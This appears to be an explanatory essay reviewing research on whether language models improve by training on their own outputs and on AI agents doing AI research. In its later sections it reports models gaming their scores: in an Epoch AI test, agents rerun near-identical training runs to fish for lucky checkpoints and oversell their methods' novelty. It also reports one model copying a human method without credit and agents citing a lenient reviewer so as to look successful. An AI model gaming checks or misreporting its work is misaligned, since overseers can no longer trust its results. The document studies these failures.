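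The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
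| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After self-training, the model's score on new problems almost tripled when it had one attempt at each, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than before.

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that other researchers had trained on GSM8K and MATH problems solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had not, but failed four that the starting model had solved.

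With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Luck also can't explain the results on code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. The trained models' answers were less varied, but raising the temperature until they were as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap.

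Yue and colleagues suggest that the starting model limits what training can find, because it writes the solutions that earn rewards. In the run above, the model made about 230 attempts at each training problem. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, the model had only about a 2% chance of finding a correct solution, unless practice on other problems made that solution more likely. A program learning chess or Go also starts by exploring, but it has far fewer moves to choose from than a language model has possible texts.

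### The case for longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *ProRL*. They argued that base models catch up only in subjects such as mathematics, which those models had already trained on heavily, and that reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities elsewhere if it runs for long enough on varied tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for thousands of steps, using a penalty to keep it close to a reference model and periodically resetting the reference so that the model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model had higher pass@k than the base model at every k and solved some tasks that the base model never had, including colouring graphs of a size not used in training.

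Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. Four of these researchers had also worked on ProRL. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that its base model did not, and failed 175 that its base model solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits part of Liu and colleagues' argument, but so were 113 of the 175 losses.

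Some of the apparent expansion disappeared with more attempts. On one graph-colouring task, the ProRL model solved 96% of problems in a single attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved 30% and the base model 40%. On three tasks, including a larger version of graph colouring, the first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training therefore seemed to expand ability on a few tasks, but the model lost more than it gained overall.

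Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same dataset. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve fewer problems than before on four of six tests, while after fine-tuning on example solutions it could solve at least as many on all six. On one test, the reinforcement learning model scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but the fine-tuned model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). A researcher who measured only pass@1 would have chosen reinforcement learning, even though that model could solve fewer problems when given many attempts.

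### Problems chosen because models fail them

Most popular mathematics tests leave little room to measure expansion, because base models already solve nearly every problem given enough attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a test from problems that base models don't solve. They started with 53,682 candidates, discarded those that a program could not mark reliably, and checked the remaining answers with stronger OpenAI models. They then gave 21 open models 1,024 attempts at each of the remaining 184 problems and kept the 181 that at least one model failed to solve.

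The test for each base model contains only problems that the model failed, so any problem its trained version solves counts as expansion, and the test can't measure shrinkage.

| Trained model | Training | Problems the base model failed | Newly solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2 |
| ProRL, first version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8 |
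| ProRL, second version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4 |

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The two distilled models solved most of the problems that their base models had failed to solve, so models of that size can solve them. The comparison is loose because the models differ in much more than the type of training. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in a closer comparison, where a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

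Skywork-OR1 did best among the models trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers sampled at a higher temperature and kept its answers varied, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest let it explore more. The second ProRL model trained for longer than the first and solved two more problems.

Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. If a model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it fails all 1,024 attempts 37% of the time. The problem then counts as unsolved, but the same model, without any training, would solve it at least once in another 1,024 attempts 63% of the time.

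### Self-training with an exact checker

The disputed results come from reinforcement learning, but the same question applies to fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, as in STaR. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested this with small programs that transform text, such as turning a full name into initials. Each task gives the model two input-output examples, and the model must write a program that also works on hidden examples. An interpreter checks every program exactly.

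Strozzi started from a version of Qwen3-4B trained on programs with up to three parts and ran two rounds of self-training. In each round, the model wrote programs for new tasks and learned from those that worked. Strozzi then tested it on 200 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, which used programs with up to four parts.

| Model | Easy, 8 attempts | Easy, 64 attempts | Hard, 8 attempts | Hard, 64 attempts |
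|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model did better than the starting model with eight attempts but worse with 64. Strozzi repeated the training three more times, and the starting model did better with 64 attempts every time. Averaged over the four runs, the first round of training added 7.2 points on easy tasks with eight attempts, and the second added only 1.9.

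Strozzi also warns that a score of zero doesn't prove a model can't do something. His starting model failed every task in some categories with five tasks or fewer, but it solved between 5% and 38% of tasks in the same categories when the sample was larger. He uses this to challenge claims of expansion that rest on base models scoring zero, such as those for ProRL. His own result is limited to one small model, one kind of task and two rounds. He also notes that his loop couldn't explore, because it learned only from correct programs the model had already written.

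### Gains from a model that never trained

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how much the set of problems a model can solve appears to expand without any training. They gave Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of the 60 problems in AIME 2025 and 2026, and it never solved 25 of them. When they tested the same untrained model again, it solved seven of those 25. By the usual definition, this counts as expansion to 28% of the previously unsolved problems.

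The model solved each of the seven problems only once in 128 attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts in the first test and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the second. Failing all 128 attempts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 2.3%.

Requiring two right answers instead of one removes all seven false gains, but the stricter rule can still produce false gains in other comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model at the start of every training run, which gave them 11 independent evaluations and 110 ordered comparisons between them. Under the stricter rule, the untrained model still appeared to gain 5.8% of its unsolved problems on average, and 13.6% in the worst comparison. The false-gain rate came close to zero only when they required five right answers.

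They replaced the fixed threshold with a statistical test. It pools the 11 evaluations into 1,408 attempts per problem and calculates how likely the trained model's result would be if its success rate had not changed. For example, the untrained model might never solve a problem in 1,408 attempts, while the trained model solves it once in 128. If the rate is unchanged, that success is equally likely to be any of the 1,536 attempts, so the chance that it is one of the trained model's 128 is 128/1,536, or about 8%. With two successes, the chance that both are the trained model's is less than 1%.

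With 60 problems, a few would look significant by chance, so the researchers adjusted the cut-off to keep the expected share of false detections at 5%. The cut-off was just under 1% in the two training runs for which they report it, so a detection would have required at least two successes. They checked the test by treating each of the 11 evaluations of the untrained model in turn as if it came from a trained one, and detected no gains.

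The losses can be false too. Many studies take one answer per problem at temperature zero, assuming the model will always answer the same way. When Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model this way twice on 200 MATH problems, it appeared to learn six problems and lose nine. Most of these changes happened because the computers process many requests together, which can slightly change the results. In a later test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

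### Whose solutions the model learned from

Xu and colleagues then compared three ways of training Qwen3-8B. Each ran for three rounds on the same stream of problems, 256 per round, and trained the model on a similar number of solutions. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the majority vote among its answers. In the second, it wrote the solutions, and they kept those that matched an answer key, as in STaR. In the third, OpenAI's larger open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the solutions, and they again kept those that matched the answer key.

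The table shows the change in average accuracy on the 60 AIME problems and how many problems each model solved significantly more often after training. It groups the problems by how often the untrained model solved them in 1,408 attempts.

| Author and judge of the solutions | Run | Accuracy (points) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
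| Qwen3-8B, majority vote | 1 | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B, majority vote | 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, majority vote | 3 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer key | 1 | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Stronger model, answer key | 1 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Stronger model, answer key | 2 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Stronger model, answer key | 3 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

Of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, training on the stronger model's solutions improved 8 to 11 per run, compared with 0 to 2 for training on Qwen3-8B's own solutions.

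The answer key did no better than the vote on these problems. The vote was already right on about 78% of the training problems, which limited how many errors the key could remove. More importantly, both methods could only choose among solutions Qwen3-8B had written. The stronger model's solutions passed through the same answer key, so the key alone can't explain their advantage. In this experiment, having a correct checker was not enough to give the model new ability. The researchers ran the answer-key version only once on these problems, so this conclusion is tentative.

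Xu and colleagues estimated how much each kind of training changed the odds of a right answer, to test whether a better teacher improves results equally on all problems. Training on the stronger model's solutions raised the odds almost seven times as much on rarely solved problems as on the others. For training on the majority vote, the ratio was about 1.2, too close to 1 to distinguish from an equal improvement on both groups.

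Most of the rarely solved problems don't meet the strict definition of expansion, because the untrained model had solved them at least once. On the ten it never solved, the stronger model's solutions led to improvement on five across the three runs and Qwen3-8B's own solutions on two, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The results show that a stronger model can make very rare successes much more common, but ten problems are too few to show whether it can help the model solve problems it could not have solved alone.

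The training was also brief, with three rounds, or about 270 weight updates, compared with thousands of steps for ProRL. Xu and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and kept the original weights fixed, which may limit what a model can learn. All the results come from one model family. The researchers say they have shown that this kind of self-training doesn't expand ability, but haven't ruled out that other kinds could.

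*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) samples many attempts to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then guides the model on problems near or beyond that edge, followed by reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This fits Xu and colleagues' result, since the teacher supplies solutions that the model rarely or never writes and reinforcement learning makes them common.

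### What self-training damaged

To measure losses, Xu and colleagues chose 1,163 MATH problems that Qwen3-8B already solved roughly half the time, and gave it 128 attempts at each before and after training. A problem counted as initially solved if at least half of the attempts were correct. To reduce the effect of chance, they counted a solved problem as lost only if its success rate fell below 41%, and an unsolved problem as gained only if its rate rose to at least 59%.

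| Training | Problems gained | Problems lost | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, answer key | 149 | 106 | 55.0 → 60.6 |
| Own solutions, majority vote | 145 | 88 | 55.0 → 59.0 |
| None | 10 | 8 | not applicable |

The untrained figures are medians over many comparisons of the model with itself, so they estimate how many problems would be lost by chance. Self-training lost 11 to 13 times as many. The model solved 711 problems before training. It lost 106 of them (about 15%) when trained with the answer key, although its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, and about 12% when trained with the vote.

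Many of these losses were large. The untrained model's success rate on a problem never changed by more than 23.4 percentage points between tests. The success rate fell by more than that on over half of the lost problems, including 60 of the 88 lost with the majority vote.

A model that gets a problem right 30% of the time will still solve it given enough attempts, so these losses are not the same as shrinkage. The rates also overstate what a user would notice, since the researchers picked problems on which small changes in ability would show. On 200 ordinary MATH problems, the model trained with the answer key gained two and lost one, and the untrained model also lost one.

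The answer key doesn't seem to protect against losses, though the comparison between it and the majority vote is weak. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training on 175 of the problems, the model trained with the answer key gained more problems than it lost in all three runs. The model trained with the majority vote did so in one run and lost more than it gained in the other two.

It is unclear how many problems Qwen3-8B lost the ability to solve after training on the stronger model's solutions. It picked up the stronger model's longer style of writing, and the share of its answers cut off at the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. A cut-off answer counts as wrong, so the researchers excluded the 177 apparent losses. Without a record of answer lengths, they would have concluded that the most effective training also caused the most losses.

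### Collapse behind a healthy vote

Xu and colleagues also used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, as Zuo and colleagues did in TTRL. They ran this three times on the AIME setup, with the same training problems in the same order. In all three runs, the model ended up repeating itself until it reached the length limit. This happened in all test answers after one round in one run, 96% after two rounds in another, and 76% after three rounds in the third.

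The vote was not a consistent warning sign of failure. In the run that failed after two rounds, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the first round and the second, and the share of attempts that agreed with it rose from 78% to 86%. Over the same round, the share of unfinished test answers rose from 47% to 96%. Training would have seemed to be going well from the vote alone. In the run that lasted three rounds, the vote's accuracy fell to 49.8% and agreement fell to 58%. In the third run, the model was so badly damaged after one round that only 34 of the 256 training problems produced a majority answer.

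Counting unfinished answers, which needs no answer key, would have revealed the damage in each case. Xu and colleagues don't claim that majority-vote rewards always cause collapse. A model trained with the same method gained 19 problems and lost nine on the easier MATH problems, where the length limit was shorter. The researchers did not test whether smaller updates would have prevented the collapse on AIME.

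## What the findings imply for AI that improves AI

Loops in which a model learns from its own verdicts are a small test of Good's idea that machines could build ever better machines, and their results support a sceptical argument:

1. To keep improving on its own, a system has to tell its improvements from its mistakes.
2. Language models are poor judges of their own work, because the same weights produce the work and the verdict.
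3. When a model trains on its own verdicts, the gains shrink within a few rounds, and longer training can reverse them.
4. Larger models and more rounds will not fix this.
5. AI research is at least as hard to judge as the mathematics and puzzles in these experiments.
6. An AI therefore cannot raise its abilities far by its own judgment, and cannot set off an intelligence explosion that way.

The conclusion covers only improvement from self-judgment, but people who say that AI can improve AI often mean something else. They may mean that it can improve with automatic checks, such as a benchmark score, or that it can do research that only experts can assess, such as choosing a question worth a month of work. An AI could fail to improve by judging its own work and still improve a lot with automatic checks, so each claim needs its own evidence.

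### How well the steps hold up

A self-improving system needs a way to tell improvements from mistakes, but it has to make that judgment itself only if it has no outside check. A chess program, for example, could change itself at random and keep whichever version won more games, without any explanation of why the change worked.

How well models judge their own work depends on the subject. Qwen 2.5 7B misjudged about a tenth of its answers to integrals, while GPT-4 did worse than chance when it checked graph colourings. Training also makes models better judges, although in the clearest cases, including DeepSeek's proof grader, the training began with outside labels.

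The levelling off has the most support, since researchers found it with written ratings, majority votes and the model's own probabilities. However, most of the models in these experiments had fewer than 15 billion weights. Companies now train much larger models, and a result from a model that solves a third of its logic puzzles may not hold for one that solves nearly all of them. Many loops also ran for only two to four rounds, but this is a weak objection because several of the longer runs ended in decline.

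The claim that scale won't help is the least secure step in the argument. Qi and colleagues found that self-judged training with revision came closer to matching the results of training on the answer key as the Gemma models got larger, though other studies showed no clear trend. Larger models also take on harder work, which in AI research includes questions nobody has answered, so their judgment has to improve faster than the work gets harder.

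### Schaul's case for closed loops

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argued that a closed system can keep improving in principle. Schaul imagined an agent inside such a system and an observer outside it. The observer measures how well the agent performs but cannot send the result back in, so the agent has to learn from an internal signal that stands in for what the observer wants. Schaul calls this process Socratic learning when the agent works in language and its outputs become its later inputs.

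Schaul sets three conditions. The agent's internal feedback must carry enough information to learn from and stay aligned with the observer's measure throughout. Its experience must remain varied enough to cover everything the observer cares about. The system also needs enough computing power and memory, which Schaul sets aside because he assumes both will keep growing. If all three conditions hold, he argues, only resources limit how far the agent can go.

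The feedback condition is the hardest to meet because a closed system can use its feedback to correct its behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself. For example, the model that learned to answer 1 to every mathematics problem received full marks from faulty feedback. Coverage can fail even when the feedback is accurate, as it did for the models that lost the ability to solve some problems while training on an answer key.

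Schaul's main example is an agent that writes mathematical proofs. The system contains a proof checker, a collection of conjectures and a store of lemmas, smaller results that help prove larger ones. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a conjecture in the collection, and may add lemmas of its own. The observer only wants to know whether the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Over time the agent might learn to write more reusable lemmas and eventually prove the hypothesis.

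Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. Because the proof checker is separate from the model, mathematics is a good example of improvement with automatic checks, but it provides little evidence about how well models judge their own work.

He also considered whether current training methods provide good enough feedback for a sealed system, and found that none did. Predicting the next word relies on real text, but it does not measure how useful an answer is and cannot extrapolate beyond the data. Human preferences reflect what people want, but they have to come from outside the system. A reward model trained on those preferences can run inside it, but the agent may learn to exploit the model.

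Schaul proposes having the agent play many narrow language games, such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for everything at once. Another critic would choose which games to play, and could decide whether to keep a game after seeing what the agent learned from it. This is easier than marking every answer, but the critic's choices still have to match what the observer wants. In the meta-rewarding experiments, the model that judged judgments had become badly biased by the second round. Schaul suggests that held-out tasks could guide the choice of games, but someone would have to supply them.

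Schaul wrote a position paper without experiments and deliberately ignored near-term feasibility. His conclusion is compatible with much of the sceptical argument, because he describes what would happen if internal feedback stayed accurate, and sceptics argue that it usually doesn't. He and the sceptics disagree more about knowledge. Schaul expects Socratic learning to take an agent far beyond its initial knowledge. This is plausible for theorems that follow from what the agent already knows, but it can't learn old lottery numbers this way, because of the limit on information that Zenil and colleagues describe.

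### Research with an automatic score

An agent doing AI research can get feedback that it doesn't generate itself. For example, it can train a small model, measure how well that model predicts text held back from training, and compare the result with the previous best. The sceptical argument doesn't apply to this kind of loop, because the measurement doesn't depend on the agent's opinion.

Agents already do well in such loops. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, gave an agent 11,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to find the best mixture of data for training a small model that handles images and text. The company fixed the model, the training code, the test and the budget. The agent's best mixture scored 62.8%, compared with 58.8% for the company's own best mixture, which it found after more than 200,000 chip-hours of comparisons and experiments. Comparing the chip-hours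 is not a fair measure of efficiency, since the agent could build on the earlier findings. The agent also found flaws in the benchmarks. That ability is useful, but it becomes dangerous if an agent exploits the flaws instead of reporting them.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. They started with a method that took 3,290 steps and had no information about better methods except that one existed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list this among several projects in which agents reportedly beat human experts on a fixed score. In another, by Wen and colleagues, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and the measure of success was the trained model's performance.

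A model can use an automatic score dishonestly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method, and neither had internet access.

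Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, but it also slowed training. The part that followed the rules achieved 15% at similar training times.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good result by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above its true level. Even if each score is accurate and external, the agent can turn luck into apparent progress by choosing among them, so the check has to cover how the agent uses the scores as well as the scores themselves. A few fresh runs of the winning method would expose the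 problem. Owen and Bye add that the models' write-ups oversold the novelty of their methods, and that people would need to check all such research carefully.

Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method derived from an unacknowledged partial copy of the human one, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the human method and gave up after several poor experiments. Having the idea was not enough, because the agents also struggled to implement it. The test covers a single innovation, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on it than models from a year ago would have.

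### Research that only experts can assess

No program can score other parts of research, such as judging whether a question is worth asking, whether an experiment would settle it, or when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of work by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when data in tables has shifted away from the data a model was trained on. The agents could not look up the findings, and the papers' authors graded the results as they would a conference submission.

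Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, GPU credits and web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised poorly motivated experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and unclear writing.

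Poor self-judgment doesn't fully explain this failure. Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults the experts later raised, including the use of hand-picked examples. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. In response, they narrowed their claims and added caveats. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither changed its basic approach after that.

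In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, most failed revisions came from bad feedback. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the feedback was mostly sound, but the agents failed to act on it. This is weak evidence that the reviewer could recognise good research, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell which kind of reviewer they had. Testing it on strong papers as well as weak ones would show which it was. If it proved reliable, they argue, developers could use it as a reward in reinforcement learning and might make quick progress.

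The agents also consulted three outside AI reviewers. One was much more lenient than the other two and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its opinion too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent that can choose which reviewer to believe can easily look successful without improving its work.

Neither agent was short of time or money. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five, and neither spent half of its model budget. Both tried their boldest ideas first and abandoned them after tests too small to show much about whether the ideas worked, which left them with the weakest approaches.

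The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that they also gave Fable 5 logs from their pilot runs and asked it to improve the software that controls the agent. In this small but direct attempt to have one AI improve another, Fable 5 showed the weaknesses it was supposed to remove, giving too much weight to a single sample and swapping some rules of thumb for others without addressing the underlying faults.

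Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. R&D World notes that members of the core team had publicly doubted that self-improving AI is near, and that they disclosed this. These biases probably matter less than they would in a close decision, because the scores were far below the threshold and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

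A more serious objection is that agents could speed up AI development considerably while remaining poor at choosing research questions, if most progress comes from raising well-defined scores. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress comes from raising scores and how much from open-ended research.

Expert judgment is also an unreliable check. In two NeurIPS experiments, two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Careful grading takes days of an expert's time, so a self-improvement loop that relied on it would get few judgments, some of them wrong.

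A much larger experiment replaced the experts with AI judges. According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. They reviewed one another's papers, reran the code and started their own journal. Two AI judges then blindly compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human ones, scoring each out of 10.

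| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Importance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Models often favour text written by models, so the agents' large lead on rigour is weak evidence that their work was better. The same bias would make their lower marks for novelty and importance stronger evidence of weakness in those areas. Rerunning the code is an external check on whether a result holds, but not on whether it matters. People chose the general directions of research, then had to sort through the papers for ones that deserved attention. When the agents picked their own topics, they often chose familiar ones or small variations on existing tests.

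### What the companies report

Companies that build these models have better access to the relevant evidence, but also a commercial interest in how it looks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites two measurements from outside the company. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. Both measurements are limited to tasks whose success someone can define in advance.

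Anthropic's internal evidence relies more on its own models. R&D World reports that one piece of this evidence is Claude's rising success in open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. In September 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. If those models consistently overrated Claude's role, they would have inflated the 26% more than the increase, so the increase is more believable. The figure doesn't measure the quality of the research.

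OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%) or writing the code that serves models to users (25%). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still had trouble with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that appeared finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

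Such mistakes matter a great deal in longer projects. Suppose an agent must complete ten tasks in a row and succeeds at each 46% of the time. It would complete all ten on the first try in about one in 2,400 projects. If it could recognise every failure and make up to five independent attempts at each task, it would finish about 62% of projects. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may lack the skill for a task altogether, so the true gain would be smaller. But the same agent could be nearly useless or fairly capable on long projects, depending on whether it has a reliable way to detect failed steps.

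### How strong the loop is

Self-improvement can speed up AI development without leading to explosive growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the difference with elasticities in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

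Suppose a 10% better AI raises research output by 5%, and 5% more research makes the next AI 4% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. An initial gain of 10% then leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and the total levels off at about 17%. If the product were 1.1, the same initial gain would lead to a further 11%, then 12.1%, and the gains would keep growing.

Weak judgment makes extra output less useful. Suppose one in ten of the changes an agent proposes is a real improvement, and its judge approves 80% of the real improvements and 40% of the rest. Out of a hundred proposals, the judge approves eight real improvements and 36 changes that are not improvements. If the agent proposes ten times as many changes, people have ten times as many approved changes to check, and still only about 18% of them are real improvements. If people can't check them any faster, research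 output may hardly rise.

A rough calculation from existing data by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although they appear to be getting stronger. Because the estimate is uncertain, the researchers also list measurements that companies could take and publish. They note that AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at the wider range of work that people value. Loops with automatic checks are especially prone to this, because they improve whatever the checks measure.

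The speed of improvement depends on how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next, a factor that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats as neglected. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the one before. If every generation takes a year, growth is exponential. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and capability grows without limit in that time. If the generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, growth is faster than exponential, but capability stays finite at every date because infinitely many generations would take infinitely long. The paper concludes that growth without limit in a finite time requires the time per generation to fall rapidly towards zero, and is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

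External checks take time. Kirgis and colleagues' persona agent used its last day for an experiment that needed nine hours on three chips and then failed. A system that relied on its own opinion could skip such experiments and iterate much faster, but it would be training on the kind of judgment that went wrong in the closed loops. A system that keeps the experiments can go only as fast as the slowest one it needs. Developers can shorten the wait by testing ideas on small models, as Prime Intellect did, but they then need a large training run to find out whether the results hold for large models.
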